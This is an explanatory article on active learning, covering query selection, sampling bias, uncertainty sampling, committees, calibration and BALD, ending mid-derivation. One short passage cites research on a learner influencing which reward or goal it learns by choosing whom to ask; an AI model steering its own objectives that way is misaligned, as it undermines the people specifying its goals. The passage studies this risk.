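# Active learning: choosing which questions to ask, and the sampling bias that results

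## What an active learner does and how a chosen sample differs from a random one

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the program chooses which examples to get answers about. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) gave an early definition in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* that covers any learning in which the program has some control over the inputs it trains on. In passive learning, by contrast, somebody draws examples at random from the population of interest, attaches the right answer (the label) to each, and gives the program the whole set. An active learner starts with unlabeled examples and requests labels a few at a time. Each request is called a query, and the source of the answers, which may be a person, a laboratory test or a slow computer simulation, is called an oracle.

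Active learners choose their examples because labels take time and money to produce. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking the words in a recording takes about ten times as long as the recording, and that marking the individual speech sounds takes about 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of talk. The image collection ImageNet, with roughly 15 million labelled pictures, took 48,940 paid annotators in 167 countries more than two years, according to *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023). Many labels in a random sample are redundant because the program could have predicted them from the others, so an active learner tries not to request those. But its queries skew the sample as well as adding information, which Mohri's lecture slides, *Active Learning*, present as the key problem of the field.

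### The query loop

This section uses a spam filter as its example, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David do when they introduce machine learning in *Understanding Machine Learning*. Suppose the owner of an inbox has 10,000 old messages, none of them marked as spam or not spam, and is willing to mark fifty. The filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and classifies the message as spam if the total passes a threshold. Most practical active learning methods follow a recipe that Dasgupta sets out in *Two faces of active learning*. Applied to the inbox, it goes as follows.

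1. Draw ten messages at random and ask the owner to mark them.
2. Fit the filter: find the word weights that agree best with the answers so far.
3. Score every unmarked message by how useful its answer is likely to be. The scoring rule is the acquisition function. A common one ranks highest the messages whose totals lie nearest the threshold, where the filter is least certain.
4. Ask the owner about the top-ranked message, add the answer to the others, and return to step 2. Stop at fifty answers.

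After the first ten answers, the filter might have a large positive weight on "winner" and a negative one on "invoice". A message that contains "winner" three times is then far from the threshold and not worth asking the owner about. A bookseller's message with an invoice for this year's prize winner lands near the threshold, so the filter selects it for the owner to label. Each answer changes the weights, which reorders the remaining messages, so each query depends on all the answers before it.

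Settles gives a demonstration with 400 artificial points in two clusters. A standard classifier reached an accuracy of 0.7 when fitted to 30 randomly chosen labels and 0.9 when fitted to 30 queried labels. This is weak evidence, because a straight line halfway between clusters spaced as Settles describes gets nearly 98 per cent of points right, and a classifier fitted to 30 random labels would usually come much closer to that than 0.7. The same survey reports a more believable gap on a real task, telling baseball postings from hockey postings. After 30 new labels, accuracy averaged over ten splits of the data was 0.81 with queried labels and 0.73 with random ones.

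### Where the queries come from

The inbox is a pool, a stock of unlabelled inputs that are all available at once, so the learner can rank them before it asks about any. In the stream setting, inputs arrive one by one, and the learner decides immediately whether to ask about each. A filter running on a phone with little memory might handle incoming mail this way. Drawing an example and finding out its label are separate steps, and often only the labelling takes much time or money. Both settings rely on this fact, which Cohn and colleagues made explicit.

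A learner can also construct its queries from scratch. For the inbox, it would write a message and ask whether it is spam. This gives the learner the most freedom, but a human oracle may be unable to label what it constructs. Settles recounts how Baum and Lang, in 1992, had people label constructed images of handwritten characters for a neural network, and found that many of the images were hybrids of several characters that nobody could read. This problem mostly disappears when the oracle is an instrument. In 2004, King and colleagues built a "robot scientist" that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast, choosing a mutant and a growth medium and recording whether the mutant thrived. By Settles's account, it cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with randomly generated experiments, but only threefold compared with running the cheapest experiment each time, which is the fairer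 comparison.

A query from a pool or a stream at least makes sense on its own, because it is a real member of the population, but fifty such queries together may not resemble the population.

### Risk, and why the sample should resemble the population

The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner can return. For the inbox, it is every possible setting of the word weights. The problem is realizable if some rule in the class makes no errors, and an analysis that does not assume this is agnostic. A filter that only counts words will almost certainly misjudge some messages whatever its weights, so the inbox needs an agnostic analysis.

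Some learners keep only their current best rule, while others keep a probability for every rule in the class. The probabilities given the answers so far are called the posterior. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, describe the prior and the posterior as states of knowledge before and after the data. Suppose there are only two filters, A and B, each with a prior probability of one half. Filter A gives the bookseller's message a 90 per cent chance of being spam, and filter B gives it 30 per cent. If the owner marks the message as spam, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

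A loss is a number for how bad a single prediction is; the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of a rule $f$ is its expected loss over the whole population of inputs $x$ and labels $y$:

$$r(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(y, f(x))\,].$$

With the simple loss, the risk is just the share of all mail that the filter gets wrong. Nobody can compute it without labelling everything, so learners use the average loss on $N$ labelled examples instead:

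$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L(y_n, f(x_n)).$$

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) point out in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that this average is a sound estimate of the risk when the rule does not depend on the examples and the examples are independent random draws from the population, meaning that every draw comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another. The average is then correct in expectation, and it approaches the risk as $N$ grows.

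Learning requires more than this, because the learner compares many rules on the same sample and keeps the one with the lowest error. The textbook condition is that the sample be *representative*, meaning that error on the sample is within some small margin $\epsilon$ of error on the population for every rule in the hypothesis class at once. The blog post *On the Definition of Uniform Convergence Property and Representativeness* explains this definition. Suppose the margin is two percentage points. The filter that does best on the sample may be two points worse than it looks, and the truly best filter may look two points worse than it is, so the chosen filter's true error is at most four points above the best filter's. If the class is not too rich, enough independent random draws will very probably yield a representative sample, and ordinary guarantees for machine learning rely on results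 of this form.

The query loop breaks the condition from the eleventh message on, because it selects borderline messages instead of drawing at random. Suppose a filter, fixed in advance, gets 1 per cent of 9,000 plain messages wrong and 30 per cent of 1,000 borderline ones. Its risk, the error rate over all 10,000 messages, is 3.9 per cent. A sample of fifty random messages would give that figure on average. A sample of ten random messages and forty borderline ones would give about 25 per cent, and further borderline queries would push the estimate towards 30. Dasgupta describes a general pattern in which the first random draws reflect the population well, but the labelled set resembles it less and less as querying continues.

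The hypothesis class determines whether this damages the learned rule as well as the estimate of its risk. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) give the example of data that follow the curve $y = x^2$ plus noise. A learner whose class contains curves of the form $\beta x^2$ can see only part of the range and still extend the curve correctly to the rest. A learner restricted to straight lines $\beta x$ fits the part it sees but predicts badly elsewhere, much worse than if its sample had covered the whole range. The straight-line class is a case of misspecification, where the truth lies outside the hypothesis class or the assumed noise model. Sloman and colleagues add that assuming a correct class is not credible in most modelling work, which seems right, at least for data as untidy as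 people's mail.

### Three things called bias

The word "bias" turns up in this literature for several different troubles, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

The average loss on the chosen examples is a systematically wrong estimate of the risk, which is the average loss on the population. For example, the filter's error rate of 3.9 per cent appeared as 25 per cent. Farquhar and colleagues call this statistical bias, and it arises whichever rule one evaluates.

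A learner is consistent if it converges to the best rule in its class as the number of labels grows without limit. An active learner can be inconsistent and converge to a worse rule. In Dasgupta's four-group example, the learner ends up with twice the error of the best rule, however many labels it requests.

In some cases, the learner is finding out what goal it should pursue, and its choice of what to ask, or whom, changes the goal it ends up with. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will take up whatever career the first parent they ask recommends. The child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor.

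A learner that picks its rule by minimising the average loss on chosen examples is minimising the wrong quantity, and Farquhar and colleagues observe that it then loses the usual guarantee of converging to the best rule. A wrong estimate of the loss doesn't always prevent convergence, though. A learner with the correct family of curves recovers the right curve from a lopsided sample, even if its average loss on that sample is a poor guide to its loss elsewhere. Sloman and colleagues take the phrase "active learning bias" from Farquhar and colleagues but define it by the loss of the trained model, whereas the earlier paper starts from the error in the estimated risk.

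The child's case is different because no fact about the world determines the career the child is supposed to be discovering. Both parents answer sincerely and the child records their answers without error, so the sample does not give a wrong estimate of any population figure. Collecting more answers of the same kind or weighting them differently would not help.

Another bias, overfitting bias, comes from judging a rule on the same examples used to learn it. It affects passive learners just as much, so Farquhar and colleagues treat it separately.

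### Where the methods came from

Statisticians were choosing their observations long before computers did. Huan and colleagues trace the subject to early twentieth-century agricultural trials, for which Ronald Fisher and his collaborators worked out how to assign treatments to plots to make a test as sensitive as possible. In 1943, Abraham Wald gave a formal measure of a design's efficiency. Jack Kiefer named and compared the competing criteria for a good design in the 1950s. In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by the information it should yield, but this usually required too much computation to be practical at the time.

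Much of this work concerned fixed designs, in which every observation is chosen before any results arrive. In a sequential design, such as the query loop, later choices can depend on earlier results. For some models this makes no difference. Sloman and colleagues note that in Bayesian linear regression with a known noise level, the most informative next observation does not depend on the answers received so far, so an experimenter could plan the whole series in advance. For most classifiers, including spam filters, it does depend on those answers.

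Machine-learning research on active learning developed around 1990. In *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* (1989), Atlas, Cohn and colleagues trained neural networks to tell whether an electrical power system was in a safe state. The error was 0.86 per cent with 3,000 random examples, and 0.56 per cent with 1,500 random examples plus 1,500 from the region where the answers so far had left the classification uncertain. David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) proposed criteria for choosing training data by the information they were expected to provide. MacKay warned in the abstract that all these criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, which "may prove to be their main weakness". The pool setting dates from work by Lewis and Gale in 1994.

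In the same year, Cohn and colleagues illustrated what can go wrong. The task was to learn a region consisting of two separate triangles. In one run, the initial random sample happened to contain no points from inside the right-hand triangle. A simple querying rule based on the uncertainty of a single network then spent its next ten rounds around the left-hand triangle without discovering the other. Fifteen years later, Dasgupta and Langford's *Active Learning Tutorial* (2009) still listed lack of consistency as the problem that all the most common heuristics face.

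The designer of an active learner first needs an acquisition function, a way to score possible queries, because without one there is nothing to assess. The next step is to estimate how many queries careful selection would save, because on some problems it saves so few that a random sample, with its simple guarantees, is the better choice. If the saving looks worthwhile, the designer works out how the chosen sample could mislead this particular learner, then either prevents the distortion through the choice of opening questions and batches or corrects for it by weighting the answers. Checking the results against answers to some randomly chosen questions shows whether that worked. Questions to people about their preferences, moral judgements and instructions are best left until all this is in place, because the answers may shift with the wording and the learner may be learning its own goal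 from them.

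## Asking where the model is uncertain or its versions disagree

The spam filter requests labels from its owner for the messages whose totals are nearest the threshold. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named this rule uncertainty sampling. They tested it on 319,463 Associated Press headlines and ten topics, such as savings bonds and Burma, each covering at most half a per cent of the headlines. For each topic, the classifier started with three headlines known to belong to that topic. In each of 249 rounds, it then requested labels for four headlines whose probability of belonging was close to 0.5.

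With 999 labels, the classifier was usually about as good as one trained on the whole collection, and in some cases a random sample had to be 500 times as large to match it. The difference was this big in large part because the topics were rare. A thousand random headlines contain only about one to five on a given topic, which gives a classifier almost nothing to learn from. Lewis and Gale also suspected that their classifier made poor use of large samples, because on six of the ten topics it did worse with all the labels than with 999. A fairer comparison is with asking about the headlines most likely to belong to the topic, since this at least finds some examples. On Burma, that method had an F-score (a measure of accuracy on rare classes, from 0 to 1) of 0.20, against 0.65 for uncertainty sampling.

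### Three scores for one model

With two possible labels, the model is most uncertain about the input whose label probabilities are nearest 0.5. With three or more, designers choose among three scores. Let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ be the model's label probabilities for one input.

- Least confidence selects the input with the highest $1 - p_1$.
- Margin selects the input with the lowest $p_1 - p_2$.
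- Entropy selects the input with the highest $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measured in bits.

The scores can disagree, as they do on these two inputs:

| Input | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 bits |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 bits |

Margin picks A, because the top two labels are almost level. The other two scores pick B.

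Least confidence is the model's estimate of the chance that its prediction is wrong, so it suits a task where all mistakes are equally bad. Margin finds the inputs where a slight change in the model would change the prediction, so it suits someone who wants accurate boundaries between labels. Entropy depends on the probability of every label and suits someone who will use the probabilities themselves, for example in forecasting. Entropy can mislead when there are many labels. If a model gives one label 90 per cent and spreads the rest evenly over a thousand others, the entropy is 1.47 bits, more than the 1 bit of a coin toss between two labels, although the model is fairly sure of its prediction. Experiments comparing the three have given mixed results. With only two labels, the choice doesn't matter because all three produce the same ranking.

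### Asking a committee

A model can be confident about a region where other models that fit the answers equally well disagree with it. This happened when Cohn and colleagues' network missed the second triangle. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed comparing several models' predictions. Their algorithm randomly draws an even number of rules, the committee, from the version space, which is the set of all rules in the hypothesis class that agree with every answer so far. It then looks for an input on which half the committee predicts one label and half the other. If the committee is large, either answer eliminates about half of the version space.

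They illustrated the benefit with the game of high-low, where a player looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1 by naming numbers and hearing whether the hidden one is higher or lower. Ten questions, each in the middle of the remaining interval, shrink it to 1/1024, whereas ten random questions leave an interval of one sixth on average. For most hypothesis classes nobody can calculate where the middle is, but choosing a question that splits the committee evenly finds it approximately.

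Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved a guarantee for a committee of two. Inputs arrive in a stream. For each one, the algorithm draws two rules at random from the version space and requests the label only if they disagree, then discards every rule that contradicts the answer. It stops after a long run of agreements. This is sensible because, from the learner's point of view, the true rule is also a random draw from the version space, so the chance that two drawn rules disagree on an input equals the chance that a single drawn rule mislabels it.

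Let $d$ be the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the hypothesis class is, and suppose every query is expected to yield at least $g$ bits of information. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm reaches an error below $\epsilon$ after looking at fewer than $m_0$ inputs and requesting fewer than

$$n_0 = \frac{10(d+1)}{g}\,\ln\frac{4m_0}{\delta}$$

labels. Since $m_0$ grows roughly as $1/\epsilon$, the number of labels grows only as its logarithm. Take $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $g = 0.67$, a value that Freund and colleagues prove for one idealised geometric problem. Reducing the error from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent then raises the bound from about 3,700 labels to about 4,100, whereas a random sample would have to grow roughly tenfold. The bound on inputs to look through rises from 83 million to over a billion. Seung and colleagues had already noticed this drawback: as the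 error falls, the wait for the next disagreement grows.

The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The problem must be realizable and the answers free of noise, because a single wrong answer would permanently discard the true rule. The learner's prior must be right to within a constant factor. The information per query must also not shrink toward zero. Freund and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers when the weights and inputs are spread almost evenly in all directions, and only after an initial phase of random labels. Even then, the $g$ they can prove shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Lewis and Gale thought the assumptions problematic for real tasks. Freund and colleagues left the noisy and agnostic cases open, though later disagreement-based algorithms cover them. Drawing random rules from the version space also takes a lot of computation. Gilad-Bachrach, Navot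 and Tishby, in *Query By Committee Made Real*, made it practical for large problems by sampling in a lower-dimensional space.

Freund and colleagues also explain why it helps to take queries from a natural stream. Suppose a learner must find two hidden numbers, and half of all future questions will be about each. If the learner constructs its own questions, it could ask only about the first number, gain a full bit of information each time, and learn nothing about the second. A random stream helps because it keeps supplying questions about both.

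### Scoring a committee of four

With noisy answers, no rule may fit them all, so practical versions train several models on the same answers and measure how much they disagree. Vote entropy uses only each member's preferred label. If $V(y)$ of the $C$ members vote for label $y$, it is

$$-\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C}\log_2\frac{V(y)}{C}.$$

Mean divergence uses the members' probabilities. If $P_c$ is the distribution from member $c$ and $\bar P$ is the average over the committee, it is

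$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\sum_y P_c(y)\log_2\frac{P_c(y)}{\bar P(y)}.$$

Suppose four spam filters, all trained on the same answers, score three messages:

| Message | Probability of spam from each filter | Votes | Vote entropy | Mean divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookseller's offer | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 2–2 | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Charity appeal | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 3–1 | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits |
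| Empty message | 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 2–2 | 1.00 bit | 0.01 bits |

Vote entropy ranks the empty message equal to the bookseller's offer and above the charity appeal. But all four filters are close to undecided about the empty message, so an answer would hardly favour one filter over another. Mean divergence correctly ranks it last. Uncertainty sampling on the averaged probabilities would wrongly rank the empty message equal to the offer, as vote entropy does, because both average 0.50.

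A common way to make a committee today is to train several neural networks from different random starting weights, or on different resamples of the labelled data. Dropout, which switches off a random part of a network during training, takes less computation because it needs only one network. If the designer leaves it on for predictions, each pass through the network acts as a slightly different committee member.

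With a language model, a designer can ask the same question several times and count the answers as votes, but all the votes come from one set of weights. If the model gives two labels equal probability, its votes will split evenly, even if every other model that fits the data would also give them equal probability. Repeated sampling therefore estimates one model's uncertainty, and is closer to uncertainty sampling than to a committee. Several different models are closer to a real committee, and *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between language models to direct experts' effort when they revise labelling instructions. Models trained on much the same text may still share mistakes, which measuring disagreement will not reveal.

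### When the probabilities are wrong

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that 80 per cent of the messages it rates as 80 per cent likely to be spam are spam. Neural networks are often miscalibrated, usually because they are overconfident. With two labels, uniform overconfidence doesn't change which inputs are queried, because it pushes every probability away from 0.5 without changing their order. With three labels, it can. For example, cubing the probabilities of inputs A and B above and rescaling them to add up to one, as an overconfident version of the same model might, gives (0.515, 0.485, 0.000) for A and (0.542, 0.229, 0.229) for B. Least confidence now picks A instead of B, while margin and entropy pick the same inputs as before.

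Errors that vary from input to input do more damage. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) scaled a digit classifier's outputs by a different random factor for each image. Least-confidence sampling then chose uninformative images and ended with lower accuracy. Their remedy estimates how badly calibrated the model is on each unlabelled input from the answers to inputs with similar predictions. It queries the worst-calibrated inputs first and uses confidence only to break ties. They report better accuracy and calibration than with the usual scores on several image collections. Exact ties between these estimates must be rare, however, so the method probably depends more on its calibration score than on uncertainty sampling.

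Overconfidence can also distort a committee's scores. Vote entropy counts only votes, so overconfidence affects it only by changing a vote. Mean divergence uses the members' probabilities, so it is more sensitive to overconfidence. If overconfidence turned the four filters' 0.55 and 0.45 for the empty message into 0.90 and 0.10, the message's mean divergence would rise from 0.01 to 0.53 bits, the same as the bookseller's offer. Both scores fail if the members are too alike, because the members will then agree even where the data leave the answer open.

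The model's probabilities may be uninformative at the start of the loop. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) describes this cold start for a pretrained language model that receives a new output layer with random weights. The model's first predictions are close to random, so any queries based on them are too.

### Uncertainty from language models

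A language model's uncertainty can be measured by looking at the probabilities of the words it generates, asking it to state a probability, or sampling several answers and comparing them. There is little evidence that any of these methods reduces the number of labels needed for training. *KA2L* (2026), which chooses its queries based on the consistency of several sampled answers, reports that systematic testing of the classic scores for fine-tuning language models has been limited.

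There is more evidence from testing, where the answers are used to estimate a model's error rather than to train it. In one comparison, *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the error of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with no worked examples in its prompt. When 400 queries were chosen using scores from a Llama 2 model of the same size, the estimate's error was about a third of what it was with 400 random queries. Choosing queries this way did not improve the estimate when the prompt included worked examples.

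Uncertainty is harder to score in longer answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that choosing examples by entropy averaged over the words of a generated answer did no better than random selection. This entropy rises when the model could phrase the same answer in more than one way, even if it is sure of the meaning, and overconfidence makes most scores low and close together. Semantic entropy avoids the phrasing problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. But after trying it, the researchers attributed the failure to the formula that reweighted the chosen examples, not to the uncertainty score, so the result is weaker evidence against word-level entropy than it first appears.

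Stated probabilities are easy to obtain. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) asks the model for the probability, from 0 to 1, that its own label is right, and sends the least certain texts to people. *HyPAC* (2026) averages ten such probabilities and subtracts the result from one. The method can fail. On one programming benchmark, one of the models gave no usable confidence figures when prompted, so the researchers had to substitute another model's. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that these probabilities are informative but that their calibration varies with the model, the task, the prompt and the way of asking.

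Whether stated or sampled probabilities work better also depends on what the designer wants to find. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared the two in 120 settings. Stated probabilities better predicted how far human annotators would disagree, while sampled probabilities better predicted which label the majority would choose. Stated probabilities are therefore the better starting point for a designer looking for questions that divide people.

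### What uncertainty sampling optimises

Uncertainty sampling sometimes reaches a lower error than training on every label in the pool, as it did for Lewis and Gale, and sometimes does far worse than random sampling. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, explain both outcomes. Most classifiers minimise a smoother substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss, because minimising the error rate directly is computationally intractable. The logistic loss also penalises correct predictions made with little confidence. When examples are chosen at random, each new label moves the model's weights, on average, in a direction that lowers the substitute loss.

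Examples near the boundary change the direction. When the boundary shifts slightly, only the inputs next to it change their predicted label, so they alone determine how the error rate changes. These are the inputs that uncertainty sampling asks about. For weights $\theta$, training loss $\ell$ and a queried example $z$, Mussmann and Liang prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla \ell(z,\theta)] = \eta\,\nabla Z_r(\theta), \qquad \eta > 0,$$

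where $Z_r$ is the population's error rate, smoothed over a band around the boundary. The learner is therefore reducing the error rate itself, even though its training procedure has not changed. The exact result requires a loss that is a straight line near the boundary, and the logistic loss adds a small error.

Unlike the logistic loss, the error rate can have many local minima, which are settings that no small change improves. An artificial problem with four clusters had minima with errors of about 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Random sampling settled at about 20. Uncertainty sampling, starting from two labelled points, ended at any of the four depending on which two they were. Mussmann and Liang then ran uncertainty sampling on 22 real datasets with opening samples of 2 to 7,000 labels. On most datasets, its average error was higher than that of random sampling for most sizes of opening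 sample. Larger opening samples reduced both the average error and the variation between runs, so starting with only two or three labels is a poor way to reduce labelling.

### When it saves labels

In a second analysis, *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) examined when uncertainty sampling reduces the number of labels needed. They measured data efficiency, the number of random labels needed to reach a given error divided by the number of queried labels needed to reach it. Across 21 datasets, data efficiency tended to be higher where the final error was lower, with a correlation of 0.79 between data efficiency and the inverse of the error. Where the final error was below 10 per cent, random sampling needed at least three times as many labels as uncertainty sampling.

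The reason is that the more accurate the model, the more labels in a random sample are redundant. In logistic regression, an example to which the model gives probability $\sigma$ carries information about the weights in proportion to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. At the boundary this is 1/4. If the model is calibrated, its average over the population lies between half the error rate and the whole of it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

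$$\frac{1}{4\,\mathrm{Err}} < \text{data efficiency} < \frac{1}{2\,\mathrm{Err}}.$$

The formula gives a saving of five to ten times for a final error of 5 per cent, and at most two times for an error of 25 per cent. It also makes Lewis and Gale's figure less surprising. For a topic that covers 0.15 per cent of headlines, a classifier that always answers "no" has an error of 0.15 per cent, and for that error the formula gives a saving of roughly 170 to 330 times.

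The formula holds for a simplified two-stage version of the method with symmetrically distributed inputs. It also assumes that queried and random labels lead to the same final classifier, so it ignores the local minima. In the neural network results that Mussmann and Liang cite, the savings follow the predicted order but are smaller than predicted, at six times for 1 per cent error, two times for 10 per cent and none for 35 per cent. Their practical advice holds despite these doubts. They recommend labelling at random until the error on test data is below about 10 per cent, then switching to uncertainty sampling. The random labelling also provides the large initial sample that their other analysis requires.

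### Signs that the queries are going wrong

Reading the last twenty or thirty queries takes little time and often reveals problems before the accuracy figures do. A series of odd queries suggests that the learner is selecting outliers. For example, a message in a language the filter has never seen contains no words with a learned weight, so its total may be near the threshold, but labelling it will help with hardly any other mail. To detect outliers, the designer can compare each query's distance to its nearest neighbours with the typical distance in the pool. *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs* (2026) uses Patron as one of its comparison methods, which spreads uncertainty scores over similar texts so that isolated high scores count for less.

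Near-duplicates are a risk when the learner requests several labels at once, because twenty copies of one newsletter all get the same score. Lewis and Gale took half of each batch from scores just above 0.5 and half from just below, so that exact copies could usually fill no more than half of it. Counting the distinct items in each batch shows whether this split is enough.

Noise is harder to see, because a question with a random answer looks just like a hard one. If the owner would mark a kind of message as spam on some days and not on others, its predicted probability of being spam stays near 0.5 however many answers come in, and the learner keeps asking about it. Asking the owner some of the same questions again later will reveal this. If the second answers match the first only about half the time, the labels are noise. Selecting by disagreement collects such cases too. For *WhoSaidIt*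 (2026), researchers had people relabel texts on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the existing labels, knowing that this would concentrate ambiguous and mislabelled examples. That is a good way to repair a dataset, but a learner limited to fifty questions would waste many of them, unless its score discounts the uncertainty that all committee members share, as BALD does.

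## Asking where the answer is expected to help most

Uncertainty and committee scores depend only on the predictions for the input being scored. They don't measure how much its label would improve predictions for other inputs, although that improvement is usually why the designer wants the label. Suppose eleven messages remain unmarked in the inbox. Ten are copies of one newsletter, so they share one unknown label, and the filter gives them a 60 per cent chance of being spam. The eleventh is an unrelated outlier with a 50 per cent chance.

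If the filter classified all eleven now, it would be expected to make 4.5 errors, 0.4 for each of the ten newsletters and 0.5 for the outlier. A label for the outlier would reduce the expected errors to 4.0. A label for one newsletter would also settle the other nine, reducing them to 0.5. Uncertainty sampling still picks the outlier, because an error probability of 0.5 is as uncertain as a prediction can be.

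### Expected error reduction

In 2001, Roy and McCallum turned this kind of calculation into a general method in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*. For the inbox, the method works as follows.

1. Take an unmarked message and imagine that the owner marks it as spam.
2. Add the imagined answer to the real ones and refit the filter.
3. Estimate the refitted filter's average loss on the other unmarked messages.
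4. Do the same for the answer "not spam", then average the two losses, weighting each by the probability that the current filter gives to that answer.
5. Repeat this for every unmarked message, and ask about the one with the lowest average.

Nobody knows the true labels in step 3, so the loss has to be estimated from the refitted filter's own probabilities. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the expected loss on a message is one minus the probability of its more likely label. For log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, the expected loss is the entropy of the prediction.

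The method worked well with the log loss, but with the simple loss it did no better than random selection, and Roy and McCallum had no explanation for this. One likely reason is that an answer lowers the expected number of mistakes only if it could change a prediction. Suppose a message has an 80 per cent chance of being spam, and the answer to a query is equally likely to move this to 90 or 70 per cent. The filter predicts spam either way, so the expected error stays at 0.2, but the entropy falls on average from 0.72 to 0.68 bits. When single answers rarely change a prediction, the simple loss gives most candidate queries nearly the same score.

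Roy and McCallum tested the log-loss version on postings from two computing newsgroups, starting with six labels. It reached 77 per cent accuracy after 16 queries, while a committee method that favours typical documents needed 68 queries. On a harder pair of newsgroups, the figures were 42 and 70 queries. In the easier task, nearly all of the first ten postings queried were tutorials or lists of frequently asked questions. These probably share vocabulary with many other postings, so their labels affect many predictions.

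The method takes a lot of computation if the designer implements it literally. With 10,000 unmarked messages and two possible labels, one query requires about 20,000 refits and 200 million predictions. There are several shortcuts:

- Update the model instead of refitting it. Roy and McCallum used a naive Bayes classifier, which needs only a few word counts changed for each new example.
- Recompute predictions only for messages that share words with the candidate.
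- Score a random subset of candidates, or a shortlist from a cheaper method such as uncertainty sampling.
- Estimate the loss on a few hundred messages.

With 250 candidates and 500 messages for estimating the loss, choosing a query takes 500 updates and 250,000 predictions. Roy and McCallum's program usually needed less than a second per query, while a person takes 30 seconds or more to label a document. But most neural networks can't be updated with so little computation.

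The estimate is also partly circular, because the model's own probabilities determine both how likely each imagined answer is and how much error remains after it. An answer that would make the model confidently wrong therefore counts as an improvement. Roy and McCallum defended this by arguing that the most useful labels usually agree with what the model already predicts for most inputs. They also reduced overconfidence by training three classifiers on random resamples of the labelled data and averaging their probabilities. Neither the argument nor the averaging helps if all three classifiers share a mistake.

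### Information about the parameters

A designer who doesn't know which loss will matter, or which inputs the model will face, can instead choose the query whose answer is expected to give the most information about the model's parameters, such as the word weights of the spam filter. Lindley's 1956 measure, based on Claude Shannon's theory of information, was of this kind. Lindley intended it for experiments whose object is "to gain knowledge about the world" and not to reach decisions. MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* derived three information-based criteria, each for a different thing that a learner might want information about. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, found an efficient way to compute the criterion for parameters and named it Bayesian active learning by disagreement,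 or BALD.

Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters, $D$ for the answers so far, and $H$ for entropy. The BALD score of an input $x$ is the amount by which its label $y$ is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior:

$$\text{BALD}(x) = H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[\theta \mid D, x, y].$$

This is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which is the average number of bits that either one gives about the other. Writing out the entropies turns it into the expected value of

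$$\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid D, x, y)}{p(\theta \mid D)} = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x, \theta)}{p(y \mid x, D)},$$

where the two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. Taking the expected value of the right-hand side gives a second form of the same score:

$$\text{BALD}(x) = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[y \mid x, \theta].$$

The second form is much easier to compute because it requires only the current posterior and the entropies of two-way predictions. The first form requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate (about 20,000 for the inbox), and then the entropy of each one, a distribution over thousands of weights.

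### Separating noise from ignorance

The second form also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Its first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The term subtracted from it is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the parameters were known. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the parameters, and only this part makes the question worth asking.

Suppose two messages both have an average probability of 0.5. For one, every hypothesis in the posterior gives 0.5, so BALD is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the other, half of the hypotheses give 0.9 and half give 0.1. Each hypothesis then makes a fairly confident prediction, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so BALD is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The first form gives the same result. There is 1 bit of uncertainty between the two equally probable groups of hypotheses, and either answer reduces it to 0.47 bits by giving one group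 a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1.

The figure of 0.53 bits is also the mean divergence of the four filters that gave the bookseller's offer probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10. Splitting the logarithm in the formula for mean divergence shows why:

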